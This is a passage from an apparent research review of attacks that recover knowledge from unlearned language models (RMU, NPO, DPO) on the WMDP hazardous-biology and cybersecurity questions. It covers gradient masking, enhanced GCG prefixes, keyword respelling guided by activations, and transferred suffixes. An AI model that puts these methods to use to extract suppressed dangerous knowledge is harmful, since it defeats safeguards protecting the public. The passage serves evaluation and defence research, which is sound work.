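One result in the paper points the other way. Dang and colleagues added a fixed noise vector to the average layer-7 representation of forbidden text and measured the relative change in later layers. In the RMU model the change was smallest at layer 8, directly after the unlearned layer, whereas in the original models the effect of noise declined with depth. This suggests that the network right after layer 7 isn't very sensitive to small disturbances. But the measure is relative to the size of the output, and RMU makes the representations larger,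 which could explain some of the effect. The measure also covers only the later layers, so it doesn't show how quickly ε changes with the tokens.

### Flat gradients and rankings

A very small gradient may not weaken GCG, because the attack uses the gradient only to rank replacement tokens. If RMU made every entry of the gradient a million times smaller and changed nothing else, GCG would produce the same shortlist. To disrupt the attack, RMU has to put the useful replacements in the wrong order, or make the differences between their gradient entries so small that rounding erases them.

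An evaluator could settle whether this happens by comparing gradient sizes in the original and unlearned models, then checking whether gradient-chosen replacements lower the loss more than random ones. Dang and colleagues report neither comparison. Their appendices contain unlearning scores for three more models, tests on other subjects, and an analysis of the overlap between the forget and retain texts, but no gradient norms and no GCG run of their own.

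For empirical support they cite the experiment on Yi-34B, writing that its results "implicitly verify our analysis". The results can't verify it, because GCG would also have failed if the knowledge were gone or if the attack had the wrong objective. The only evidence for the derivation is the GCG failure it is meant to explain.

Łucki and colleagues also count this experiment twice. When introducing their own work, they cite both papers as reports that GCG is ineffective against RMU, although only one of the two teams ran the attack.

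### What the small-error assumption would really support

A small ε does limit how much an attacker can change the loss, but this is a different consequence from the one in the derivation. If the representation stays within a distance δ of c·u for every prompt the attacker can try, then any two of those prompts have representations at most 2δ apart. If K is the steepest slope of J∘g in that region, switching from one prompt to another changes the loss by at most 2δK, however many tokens the attacker replaces. In the sine example, no move, however long, can gain more than 0.02, even though the slope is steep.

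If the assumption held for every prompt, it would be an argument for real robustness, because the attacker would have no good prompt to find, whatever the gradients looked like. But RMU trains the model to produce c·u on research papers and similar text, and an attacker can ask the same question in a prompt that looks nothing like a research paper. If some of these prompts produce activations outside the region around c·u, the bound no longer applies to them, and a flat gradient inside the region doesn't show whether such prompts exist.

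Dang and colleagues checked how well representations line up with u. With larger values of c, the cosine similarity between the two peaked at about 1. But they used the forget texts from RMU's training, and they averaged each text's token representations before comparing them with u. Averaging can hide large differences between tokens, and it can't show where in a text the disturbance begins.

### A disturbance that one token switches on

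Łucki and colleagues examined the individual tokens of one test question. Token 23 triggered the disturbance, which persisted through the rest of the prompt, including all the answer options. The partial exceptions were a few formatting tokens at the end, such as the marker that closes the user's turn, which differed more from the rest.

This contradicts the idealised assumption in two ways. The tokens before the trigger are far from c·u, although they belong to a forbidden question. Later layers can still use them when processing the rest of the prompt, so information can flow from those positions to the output, and gradients can flow back. The tokens after the trigger are also less alike than "small error" suggests. Their cosine similarity exceeded 0.8, but two vectors of equal length with a similarity of exactly 0.8 are separated by 63% of that length. Some pairs were presumably much closer,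 since 0.8 is the lower end of the range.

Łucki and colleagues compare RMU to a Heaviside function, a step function that is 0 up to some threshold and 1 beyond it. The function is flat on either side of the threshold, so its gradient there is zero.

Their evidence for the step comes from moving along a prompt, but an attacker needs to know what happens when a token in the prompt changes. Noise that starts abruptly at token 23 could still change gradually if someone shifted that token's input vector little by little towards a harmless word. The heat map of one question doesn't show whether it would, but an evaluator could test this by making those shifts and recording the noise after each one.

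A second analysis by Łucki and colleagues gives some support for an on-off switch. They plotted representations of Wikipedia text and WMDP questions along the two directions in which they varied most, and a straight line separated the two groups almost perfectly. But they had discarded the first 40 tokens of every WMDP question to make sure the noise had already begun. This also removed the tokens near the onset, where any half-disturbed representations would be. Their chats with the model fit the idea of a trigger as well. The model's output for the harmless question about bacteria also degraded when they replaced "bacteria" with "viruses" or "pathogens".

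### A toy switch

A toy model shows how such a switch could defeat a gradient attack. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to RMU. Let s be a score for how strongly a prompt resembles forbidden text, and let the noise level be

n(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20s))

The noise is fully on when s is well above zero and off when s is well below it. The forbidden question starts at s = 1, and the attacker wants to lower n.

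| Score s | Noise level n | Slope of n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000004 |
| 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| −1 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000004 |

At s = 1 the slope is about 4×10⁻⁸. Suppose some edit to the prompt would move s from 1 to −1. GCG estimates the effect of an edit by multiplying the slope by the size of the change, giving a predicted fall in noise of about 8×10⁻⁸. The noise actually falls from almost exactly 1 to almost exactly 0, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about 12 million. The gradient is flat even though a successful edit exists, which is the definition of gradient masking.

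The slope has the correct sign, since lowering s lowers the noise, so an attack that ranked edits only by their effect on n, with perfect arithmetic, would still pick good edits. But real attacks have limited precision. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, n(1) rounds to exactly 1, so the standard formula for the slope, 20·n·(1 − n), gives exactly 0. The attacker's loss also depends on how likely the target phrase is, which many irrelevant swaps can affect. A swap that makes the phrase slightly more natural, with a predicted gain of 0.001, will rank far above the swap that would turn off the noise.

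GCG checks the true loss, which offers some protection against bad estimates. If a single swap could move s to −1 and GCG checked that swap, the attack would find it. But a question may contain several specialist words, each of which can keep the noise on. Suppose each useful swap lowers s by only 0.5. The first swap, from 1 to 0.5, reduces the noise by less than 0.0001, and a second lowers the noise only to one half. The attacker therefore has little reason to keep the first swap, based on either the gradient or the true loss.

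In the real model, some edits turn off the noise while keeping the meaning of a question. Łucki and colleagues found such edits for Zephyr-7B without using gradients, by changing how trigger words split into tokens. The flat-everywhere interpretation is therefore wrong for that model. Their finding doesn't show that the gradients are flat, because a working edit can exist whether or not the gradient points to it.

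### Where the original attack put its tokens

The activation study also suggests reasons for GCG's failure on Yi-34B that are unrelated to gradients. One is the position of the added string, which GCG placed after the question. A token's representation doesn't depend on later tokens, so the string couldn't change the representation of any word in the question. If Yi-34B behaves like Zephyr-7B, the trigger had already fired before the model reached the string, and the representations of the rest of the question were full of noise.

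A suffix could still work in principle. RMU usually leaves the earliest layers unchanged, and later tokens might pick up the content of the question there. The suffix would then have to keep both its own tokens and the answer's tokens free of noise. Nobody has shown whether such a suffix exists. If none does, the original experiment failed because it searched for a string in the wrong position, and even perfect gradients would not have helped. When Łucki and colleagues redesigned the attack, they put the string before the question so that it could act before the trigger fired.

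The target phrase was another likely obstacle. The attack works only if the model continues an answer it has begun, which is a reasonable assumption for a model that has only learned to refuse. Łucki and colleagues tested this assumption on RMU by skipping the search and giving the model a question and the beginning of a correct answer. They tried beginnings of various lengths, and the model produced gibberish after all of them.

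This amounts to giving GCG its target, and the knowledge still didn't come back. Łucki and colleagues conclude that a straightforward application of GCG is "doomed to fail", and warn more generally that GCG can make noise-based unlearning look better than it is. The biology output on Yi-34B fits their account, because it opened with words from the target and then broke down. The search had made some progress towards its objective on that question, but that progress didn't lead to the answer.

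The test with supplied answers doesn't prove that every prompt that reaches the target will fail. It left the question unchanged, so the trigger was always present, whereas a prompt found by GCG might reach the target by turning off the noise. But GCG's loss doesn't favor such a prompt over one that produces the same few words and leaves the noise on. This objective mismatch could explain the failure on the biology question even if the gradients were perfectly informative. The cybersecurity question is harder to interpret, since a search that makes no progress towards its target could have failed because of poor gradients, a badly placed string or too few steps.

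## A prompt attack redesigned for RMU

The RMU model writes gibberish even after the start of a correct answer, so Łucki and colleagues needed an attack that does more than force that opening. Their redesigned attack, enhanced GCG, is meant to prevent the gibberish from starting. In the version of their paper published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, they report that it raised the RMU model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9%. The original model scored 64.4%.

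### From a target phrase to a target model

*FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) had already reported problems with target phrases on models trained to refuse. Llama-2, for example, could begin with a compliant sentence and then refuse, so an attack could fail even with a loss close to zero. The search also tended to find prompts that quoted part of the target phrase, which encouraged the model to repeat those words without changing what it wrote next. This copying might explain why one answer from Yi-34B began with words from the target and then broke down. The wording of the target also matters, because a search can waste most of its effort on forcing an unlikely word. Llama-3-8B assigned one natural opening word about 500 million times the probability of another.

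They replaced most of the target phrase with a target model. The attacker takes a second model that already behaves as desired and searches for a prompt that makes the defended model resemble it, either in output probabilities or internal activations. Thompson and Sklar had to create the second model by fine-tuning a copy of the defended one on harmful text, while Łucki and colleagues used Zephyr-7B as it was before unlearning.

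With h(t) and h₀(t) again standing for a token's representation in the unlearned and original models, the main part of the attacker's loss is

representation loss = average over tokens t of the question and answer of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

This loss has the same form as RMU's retain loss, but the attacker applies it to forbidden questions and lowers it by changing the prompt instead of the weights.

The attack compares the two models at the three layers that RMU altered. All later layers are identical, so if every token's representation matched after the last altered layer, the outputs would match too. Optimizing for the target phrase does not guarantee this. In practice the match is never perfect, and the loss leaves out the prefix's own tokens, but a low loss is still much closer to what the attacker wants than the target phrase is.

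In Thompson and Sklar's version, the second model reads the request without the added string, so its representations stay fixed during the search. Łucki and colleagues let the original model read the string too, and found that this worked much better. They acknowledge that the representations might then drift from those of the original question. For instance, a prefix could make both models misread the question in the same way and still have a low loss. The WMDP score is a check on this, since a model that misreads the questions will not answer many correctly.

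Besides placing the added string before the question, the attack makes several other changes based on how RMU behaves. The loss covers the question's tokens as well as the answer's, because the noise may begin in the question, and it gives more weight to early tokens. The search starts with an easier prompt and uses the result as the starting point for a harder one.

### Credit for partial progress

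A made-up example shows why a loss spread over the whole question can guide a search better. Suppose a 100-token prompt has trigger words at positions 23, 50 and 80, and any active trigger makes every token from its position onward noisy. A good prefix has to neutralise all three triggers, and the search deals with them one at a time.

| Triggers neutralised | Noisy tokens | Is the answer noisy? |
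|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | Yes |
| The one at 23 | 51 | Yes |
| Those at 23 and 50 | 21 | Yes |
| All three | 0 | No |

A loss that depends only on the answer may barely change until the last trigger is neutralised. The representation loss falls each time a trigger is neutralised, so the attack can keep a prefix that neutralises only one. Nobody has measured whether RMU's noise decreases one trigger at a time like this. If it does, the new loss would help even a search that picked its candidates at random, because the attack checks the true loss before keeping a change.

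### Results on WMDP

Łucki and colleagues optimised the attack on six WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model got wrong. They searched for universal prefixes, each a single string placed before every question in the benchmark. Six questions are less than 0.5% of the biology set, so nearly all of the gain came from questions the search had not used. A single prefix is also too short to contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the knowledge must have come from the model.

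| Questions | Model | Original | Unlearned or safety-trained | Under attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | RMU | 64.4% | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% |
| Biology | NPO | 64.4% | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47% |
| Biology | DPO | 64.4% | 27.9% | 49.0% | 58% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 42.6% | 27.7% | 35.3% | 51% |
| Cybersecurity | NPO | 42.6% | 32.7% | 37.0% | 43% |
| Cybersecurity | DPO | 42.6% | 33.5% | 36.7% | 35% |

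The biology result for RMU is far too large to be due to chance. The team compared 24 prefixes, whose scores varied widely. If 53.9% was the best of those scores, selecting the highest would typically inflate the result by less than 3 points. RMU's gain of 7.6 points on cybersecurity is also well beyond chance. But the three recovered shares for cybersecurity are too uncertain to rank, because an error of 1.5 points in accuracy would shift the NPO and DPO shares by about 15 points.

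The results also depend on how the prompt is formatted. Zephyr-7B is a chat model, and its chat template adds markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The scores in the table are for prompts without these markers. With them, the attack raised RMU's biology score from 31.7% to 51.4%, compared with 63.5% for the original model, so it recovered 62% of the lost score. The recovered share was 55% for NPO and 53% for DPO, a smaller gap between the methods than without the template. A prefix that worked in one format could be nearly useless in the other. With one prefix, the model scored 51.4% with the template and 31.2% without it.

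If RMU's noise still hid the useful gradients under the new loss, RMU should have been harder to attack than NPO and DPO, which don't inject noise. On biology, it was the easiest of the three to attack. But the comparison favours the attack on RMU, because the extra weight on early tokens and the loss over the question itself were designed specifically for RMU, while the attacks on NPO and DPO used the general version.

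### A much weaker result on the same model

In August 2026, Diamant and colleagues ran enhanced GCG on the same public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, using the official code. They recovered far less:

| Questions | Model | Original | Unlearned | Under attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | RMU | 65.9% | 31.7% | 36.4% | 14% |
| Biology | NPO | 65.9% | 25.3% | 51.7% | 65% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 41.8% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 5% |
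| Cybersecurity | NPO | 41.8% | 32.5% | 36.8% | 47% |

Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU is considerably more robust than the other methods they tested, but the earlier result contradicts this for Zephyr-7B. Łucki and colleagues had already found prefixes that raised the same model's biology score above 50% in both prompt formats. Diamant and colleagues reached only 36.4%, so they missed prompts that were known to exist.

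Diamant and colleagues also trained an RMU version of Llama-3-8B, whose biology score rose only from 25.0% to 28.1% under attack. But the training had badly damaged the model, lowering its MMLU score from 60.1% to 40.2%, and it correctly answered only 26% of the safe biology questions that the original had answered perfectly. Its resistance to the attack may reflect a general loss of ability in biology, so it is poor evidence that RMU can selectively make dangerous knowledge inaccessible.

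It isn't clear why the two teams got such different results on Zephyr-7B. Diamant and colleagues list a penalty for unnatural text among the attack's settings, whereas Łucki and colleagues say they dropped it. The penalty restricts which prefixes the search can use. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since some of the 24 prefixes that Łucki and colleagues compared scored below 40%.

These explanations don't account for the attack's success against NPO, where the same code recovered most of the lost accuracy. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) also reports that NPO lost much of its unlearning effect under enhanced GCG. So the attack seems fairly dependable on a model without injected noise and much less so on RMU. Gradient masking would produce this pattern, as would a loss with long flat stretches where any local search gets stuck.

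### Masking or the wrong objective

A gradient depends on the loss being differentiated, so an RMU model's gradients may be useless for making a target phrase more likely but still help an attacker bring the model's representations closer to the original model's. This is the simplest interpretation of Łucki and colleagues' results, since their attack still used gradients and succeeded after they changed the loss.

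The success doesn't prove that the gradients helped, though, because a search of this type can work well with a good loss alone. According to Diamant and colleagues, most of the changes that enhanced GCG tries are gradient-guided substitutions, but it also deletes, inserts and swaps tokens. Thompson and Sklar's own search used no gradients to choose tokens. It drew candidates from a language model's predictions, checked their true loss, and succeeded on 96% of harmful requests to Llama-2, compared with 56% for GCG.

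Because the attacker computes the new loss at the altered layers, it avoids any masking that arises later in the network, but it can't avoid masking in the altered layers themselves. Suppose that h = c·u + ε for a noisy token, as in the idealised model that Dang and colleagues used to argue that the gradient vanishes. If the original model's representation h₀ is held fixed, then

gradient for a prompt token = 2(h − h₀) · (rate at which ε changes with that token)

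If ε doesn't change with the prompt, this gradient is also zero. So if gradients did contribute to the attack's success, small changes in the prompt must have changed the noise at some point in the search.

If h₀ changes with the prefix and the attacker differentiates through both models, the gradient gains a second term, −2(h − h₀) · (rate at which h₀ changes). This term can be large even where the noise is completely flat. Following it would move the original model's representation towards the noise without switching the noise off, so a large gradient would not necessarily be useful.

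There is more direct evidence that the old objective was at fault. Łucki and colleagues had the original model complete WMDP questions, then measured how likely those completions were under the RMU model after each of the 24 prefixes. They report this as perplexity, e raised to the average negative log probability per token. Lower perplexity means more likely text, so perplexity ranks the prefixes in the same order as a GCG loss with those completions as its targets. Without a prefix, the perplexity was about 2,300.

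In the chat format, prefixes with lower perplexity tended to have higher accuracy, but only up to about 40% accuracy. Beyond that, the prefixes with the highest accuracy did not have the lowest perplexity. Without the chat template, perplexity stayed almost constant once accuracy had passed a certain point. Because of this objective mismatch, a perfect search for the most likely target text would probably have missed the best prefixes.

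The same data suggest that mismatch only partly explains GCG's failure on Yi-34B. An accuracy of 40% in the chat format corresponds to a recovered share of about 26%, so a search that made the right text probable should have recovered some knowledge. Other causes may include uninformative gradients or the position of the added string. The comparison is imperfect because all 24 prefixes came from the new attack, and GCG's target on Yi-34B was a restatement of the question rather than an answer from the original model.

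No published ablation separates these causes. Łucki and colleagues write that GCG can recover substantial accuracy after "small changes in the loss function", but they also changed the position and length of the string, the starting points and the kinds of edits the search could make. They give no WMDP score for standard GCG on RMU, NPO or DPO. Running the redesigned attack with the old target-phrase loss would show how much accuracy drops without the new loss. Running it with the new loss and randomly chosen candidates would show whether the gradients helped.

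*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) comes closer to the second of these tests. It describes attacks on unlearned models with GCG and AutoPrompt, which use gradients to choose tokens, and with BEAST, which uses perplexity. But BEAST normally builds its string from left to right, while GCG edits a complete string, so a difference in their success could come from their search methods.

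Whatever the mix of causes, a failed GCG run is weak evidence that these defences work. Łucki and colleagues warn that "noise-based unlearning can produce misleadingly positive results during evaluation with GCG". As a precaution, an evaluator can first supply the start of a correct answer, which requires no search. If the model still writes gibberish, using GCG to make the same words likely may not bring the knowledge back either.

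### What the attacker needs

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) objects that the methods of Łucki and colleagues mostly cannot be used on black-box models because they require the model's weights. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more access than RMU's designers did. Their attack uses the unlearned model's weights, the original model and questions about the forbidden subject, but a customer of a company that keeps its weights private has only the questions.

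An attacker needs this access to find the prefix, but the prefix is ordinary input, so anyone who can send a prompt to the same model can then use it. The result therefore shows that a prompt can still recover the knowledge after RMU, but not that a customer could find that prompt. The risk is most direct when a developer publishes a model's weights and someone else offers the same model as a service.

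Łucki and colleagues say that the original model isn't strictly necessary, because an attacker could fine-tune the unlearned model to undo the protection and use the result as the reference. But that attacker would already have a model that answers the questions, so the prefix would only be useful for getting answers from a copy that somebody else controls. Needing the original model is no obstacle for an evaluator, since the developer who did the unlearning has it.

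### Fluent answers and correct answers

Łucki and colleagues found it fairly easy to obtain prefixes that made the RMU model write fluently about WMDP questions, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. A WMDP score of 53.9% therefore doesn't mean the model could explain its answers.

They let the RMU model write 50 tokens after each question and used the original model to measure the text's perplexity. The prefixes that produced the most natural text had widely varying WMDP scores. In the chat format, some of the highest-scoring prefixes produced less natural text than lower-scoring ones. A prefix could thus restore the model's ability to choose the right letter without restoring its ability to hold a conversation.

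Counting every fluent, willing reply as a success would overestimate how much knowledge an attack had recovered, while looking only for readable answers could miss knowledge that shows up in the model's choice of letter on multiple-choice questions. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of unlearning research in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, arguing that multiple-choice accuracy overlooks what a model writes when it answers freely. The recovered share of 70% probably understates how well the defence works against an attacker who wants usable instructions. But the letter choices are enough to show that the knowledge survived, because a model that had lost it could not pick the right letter so often.

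### The remaining gap

Even the best biology result left RMU 10.5 points below the original model. Some of this gap may come from the prefix itself, since a long string of unnatural text could confuse any model. Łucki and colleagues do not report the original model's score with the prefix. If that score were 60%, for example, the recovered share would be 80% instead of 70%.

A universal prefix must also work despite the trigger words in every question. A separate prefix for each question might recover more, but it could more easily give away the answer. Diamant and colleagues dropped a different attack for this reason, after the language model that wrote its prompts kept including clues. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap, because Łucki and colleagues restored the biology score to 64.7% by removing certain directions from the RMU model's activations, without changing its weights.

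## Token edits chosen without gradients, and prompts transferred between models

Enhanced GCG still drew most of its candidate changes from gradients, so its success doesn't show whether an attacker needs them. Łucki and colleagues also attacked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B by editing the questions, without computing gradients. They first tried paraphrasing the questions, translating them into less common languages and changing the chat format, but none of these made the model much more responsive. Altering keywords so that they split into unusual tokens worked to some extent.

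There was reason to expect this, because RMU changes only early layers, and earlier research had found that the early layers of language models mostly encode surface features of text. A defence in those layers might detect forbidden subjects largely by particular words.

### Edits at regular intervals

In the first experiment, Łucki and colleagues inserted extra characters at regular intervals in the WMDP biology questions. They tried 13 kinds of insertion, including one that picked a random character each time, and six spacings, from every character to every fifteenth. The RMU model became more open to discussing hazardous subjects in conversation, but its WMDP score did not change significantly.

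Dense regular edits break up every word, including those the model needs to understand the question. Sparse regular edits miss some of the trigger words, and a single missed trigger may spoil the answer because the noise persists once it starts.

The odds of success fall quickly as the number of triggers grows. Suppose a question contains ten triggers and a blind edit to each has a one-half chance of disabling it. All ten edits succeed only once in 1,024 attempts. An attacker who can see which triggers are still active can disable them one at a time, in about two attempts each, or 20 in total.

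### Edits where the noise begins

The second experiment gave the attacker that information. The search runs the RMU model on a question and reads each token's activation after layer 7. It compares these activations with the direction in which RMU shifts activations on forbidden text, which Łucki and colleagues had calculated from the average difference between the original and unlearned models. It finds the first token whose activation points too strongly in that direction and makes a small random change to the text there. It repeats these steps until no token exceeds a chosen threshold or the search reaches its limit.

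At one threshold, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same edited questions, compared with a gap of 34.5 points on unedited questions.

Łucki and colleagues print one question before and after editing. The RMU model answered the unedited version with disconnected fragments. After the edits, it chose the correct option, then wrote a fluent quiz about cell division. The search changed more than a dozen words, some of them ordinary. It kept the specialist word that set off the noise in their activation study, but changed the text just before it. The trigger may therefore depend on context as well as on the word itself, though the comparison is loose because the prompt formats differed.

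### How much a gap of 2.2 points can hide

A small gap between the two models could mean that the edits restored the RMU model's score or that they ruined the original's. Łucki and colleagues state the gap as a number but show the two scores only as curves on a chart. The possibilities below use invented scores for the original model and calculate the recovered share against its real score of 64.4% on unedited questions:

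| Original model on edited questions | RMU model on edited questions | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.8% | 81% |
| 45% | 42.8% | 37% |
| 35% | 32.8% | 8% |

The last row is unlikely because Łucki and colleagues write that well-placed edits "greatly improved" the score, and they chose inserted characters that had little effect on the original model. But the gap alone doesn't determine what share of the lost accuracy the edits recovered, so it can't establish that they recovered nearly all of it.

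The edits can't have supplied the answers, because the search never uses them. It responds only to the noise.

A second measurement suggests that the edits do have a drawback. Łucki and colleagues ran the same perplexity test on the edited questions as on their 24 prefixes. Without edits, the RMU model's perplexity on the original model's continuations was about 2,370, some 1,600 times the original model's own. With edits it fell as low as 22, about 16 times the original's. But at the strictest threshold they list, which requires the most editing, it was 73. Beyond some point, further edits probably damaged the question more than they reduced the noise.

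The same figures are also relevant to whether standard GCG had the wrong objective. The fall in perplexity from 2,370 to 22 corresponds to a fall in the average loss per token from 7.8 to 3.1, so an attack that targeted the original model's continuations would have ranked these edited questions above the unedited ones. For prompts of this kind, that objective favoured edits that worked. The figures don't show whether the gradients also favoured them, or whether GCG's usual targets, which restate the question, would have ranked them as highly.

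### Reading activations instead of gradients

The search is gradient-free because it only runs the model forwards. It finds the direction by averaging activations and chooses an edit by comparing vectors, so it doesn't use the information that gradient masking hides.

An attack that reads activations is still white-box, but activations can be informative where gradients are not. If RMU's noise behaves like the toy switch, its level is high even where its slope is close to zero. The attacker can read the level at each token to find where the noise starts. A successful edit should make the noise start later in the prompt, so the attacker can see progress even if the answer is still gibberish.

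Dang and colleagues concluded from their gradient analysis that an attacker can't find the best replacement tokens for an RMU model. That conclusion applies at most to attackers who follow gradients. An attacker who reads activations only needs tokens that don't trigger the noise, even if they aren't the best ones.

Together, the two experiments show that random sampling can reveal little about masking in RMU. On an image classifier, random changes that succeed where gradients fail suggest masking. Here, the regular and random insertions achieved almost nothing, so this sign of masking did not appear, even though working edits existed. Applying a few dozen patterns to every question is also a much smaller search than drawing thousands of random changes for each one.

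The success of the guided edits doesn't count as the sign of gradient masking either. Athalye and colleagues' test compares searches over the same set of inputs, but the guided search edited the question's words, while GCG only added tokens around them. GCG might have failed because no added string works, even with perfect gradients. A fair comparison would let a gradient attack edit the same words, or restrict the activation-guided search to an added prefix.

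### The same edited questions on other models

Łucki and colleagues next gave the edited questions to an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model. They had chosen the edits using only Zephyr-7B's activations. Mixtral's accuracy on WMDP biology "improved by up to 29%".

They don't say whether the increase of up to 29% is relative or in percentage points. They write "p.p." for points elsewhere in the paper, which slightly favours the relative reading, but authors often use a plain percentage sign for points too. If the unlearned Mixtral started at 30%, for example, a relative increase of 29% would take it to about 39%, and an increase of 29 points would take it to 59%. With 1,273 questions, even the smaller gain would be far beyond chance, so the edits did transfer, but how well they transferred is uncertain. The 29% figure is also for the best of several thresholds.

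This kind of attack fits the threat model that RMU's designers had in mind. Someone could download a public RMU model, use its activations to prepare questions, and send them to a different RMU model that a company serves online. The attacker would need no access to the second model's weights, activations or gradients. Transfer may be harder between less similar models. Zephyr-7B and Mixtral both derive from Mistral AI's models and split text into tokens in much the same way, which matters because the attack works by changing those splits.

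The edited questions also drew more knowledge out of the NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr-7B. Neither method injects noise, so turning off RMU's noise can't explain those gains. All three kinds of training may teach a model to react to the surface form of forbidden text, and unusual spellings may weaken that reaction. If so, some of the gain on RMU may have the same cause, and that part would not be evidence about RMU's gradients in particular.

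### Suffixes optimised before unlearning

A prompt can also transfer from a model to its unlearned version. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* with a method they call the Dynamic Unlearning Attack. They made ten unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, each trained to forget a different subject from the RWKU benchmark, such as the novelist Stephen King. For all ten they used NPO, a variant of gradient ascent. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by making the text to be forgotten less likely, and NPO does this more slowly to avoid wrecking the model.

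The attack resembles GCG and searches for a single suffix that makes the correct answers to many questions more likely. In one version, the attacker runs the search on the unlearned model. In the other, the attacker has only the original model, so they find a suffix there and use it on the unlearned one.

Yuan and colleagues also varied what the attacker knew about the test. The most informed attacker optimised the suffix on the test questions themselves. Another used different questions about the same subject, written by GPT-4, and the least informed used only questions about other subjects. The researchers compared these attacks with no attack and with a hand-designed attack, in which GPT-4 reworded each question to press the unlearned model for an answer. They chose the most effective of the benchmark's nine types of hand-designed attack.

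They scored replies by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. This gives credit for partly correct answers. If the reference answer is "Durham, Maine", a reply that names the wrong town in Maine scores 50%.

The attack raised the average score by at most 15.25 points. Suffixes found on the original model did almost as well as those found on the unlearned model, and did better when the attacker had only other questions about the same subject. The attack achieved less when the attacker knew less about the test, but it still beat the hand-designed attack.

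Yuan and colleagues summarise the result as recovering knowledge in "55.2% of the questions" without access to the unlearned model. The figure appears to be the average score under attack, not the share of questions newly recovered by the attack. Elsewhere in the paper, models unlearned with NPO score 40.3% on the forget questions without an attack, and adding 15.25 points gives roughly 55%. On direct questions, the original model scored 70.3% and the NPO models 39.0%, so the best gain is still substantial, at about half of what unlearning had removed.

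The controls don't include random suffixes, which would show how much of the gain came from the optimisation. A suffix optimised on the test questions might also carry hints about their answers. Some attackers had only other questions to work with, so their gains, though smaller, are better evidence that the knowledge came from the model.

### Why this says little about RMU

The Dynamic Unlearning Attack shows that an attacker can break an NPO model without seeing it, but it doesn't show the same for RMU, which works differently. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), classifies NPO as a method intended to remove knowledge by reversing training, and RMU as one that redirects internal representations and only suppresses what the model says.

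A suffix that makes the original model more likely to answer correctly could leave RMU's noise fully on when transferred to an RMU model. The original model has no injected noise, so searching on it doesn't favor suffixes that avoid RMU's triggers. The suffix also comes after the question, by which point the noise has probably begun. Edits found on another RMU model are more likely to transfer, because that search favored edits that avoid the noise.

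There seems to be no published test of prompts optimised on an original model and then used on its RMU version. In one of the closest experiments, Diamant and colleagues searched for their enhanced GCG prefixes on the unlearned model itself, rather than on the original.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes a suffix search on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and on its RMU version. RMU had lowered the model's WMDP biology score from 58.6% to 31.5%. The researchers sampled a question that the original model answered correctly regardless of the order of the options, then searched for a suffix that would produce the answer. The search produced text about related biology on the original model, but the output remained gibberish on the RMU version. This result resembles the failure on Yi-34B and, as evidence, has the same weaknesses.

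Running both versions of the Dynamic Unlearning Attack on an RMU model would help test for gradient masking. On the NPO models, suffixes found on the unlearned model did about as well as those found on the original, so unlearning doesn't seem to have made the gradients much less useful. If suffixes from the original model worked on RMU and suffixes from RMU's own gradients did not, masking would be a strong explanation. If both failed, the result would be much harder to interpret, because a search on the original model wouldn't favor suffixes that avoid the noise.

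### What a transferred prompt proves

Gradient masking requires that a working prompt exists and that the defended model's gradients fail to reveal it. A successful transfer proves only the first condition, because the attacker found the prompt without using those gradients. Łucki and colleagues report no gradient attack on the Mixtral model, which leaves open whether one would have succeeded.

Working edits are already available for Zephyr-7B, so an evaluator could test whether gradients fail to identify them by computing the gradient at an unedited question and checking whether it ranks the edits that reduce the noise above random ones. Many of those edits split a word into more tokens, but GCG's estimate covers only the replacement of one token by another. The evaluator would therefore first have to find working edits that leave the number of tokens unchanged.

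## Black-box and white-box attacks compared on the same models

Running black-box and white-box attacks on the same model is a more direct check for masking. A black-box attack outperforming a white-box one is the strongest of the five signs of masking, but it is weak evidence unless both attacks were given a similar chance to succeed. Few studies of unlearning have run both.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

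Both attacks should be run on the same model and the same questions. If one attack must use a single prompt for every question and the other can use a new prompt for each, the second could score higher even if its search method is no better.

The comparison should also use the same measure of success for both kinds of attack. On multiple-choice questions, a model that writes gibberish scores zero if it has to write the letter of its answer, but not if the evaluator takes the letter with the highest logit. An attack that only gets the model to answer in the right format can therefore raise the score a lot under the first rule and little or not at all under the second.

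Budgets are harder to match because different attacks use different resources. GCG uses computing time, while a conversational attack may need only a few queries, written by a second language model or a person. Hours of human work can't be converted into GCG steps. An evaluator can instead give each attack more of whatever it uses until its success rate stops rising, then compare the results.

Tuning also counts as part of the budget, because a white-box attack has many settings, and those that work well against one defence may work poorly against another. A white-box attacker could also start the search from any successful black-box prompt, so a well-run white-box attack should never score lower than the black-box attack. If it does, the cause may be misleading gradients or an inadequate search, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

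### The 2026 stress test

Diamant and colleagues ran the same three attacks on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, each unlearned with five methods: RMU, NPO, SimNPO, OrthoGrad and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO that doesn't need a reference copy of the model. OrthoGrad removes from each unlearning step the part that would interfere with retained knowledge. ELM trains the model to avoid words that it associates with expertise in the forbidden subject.

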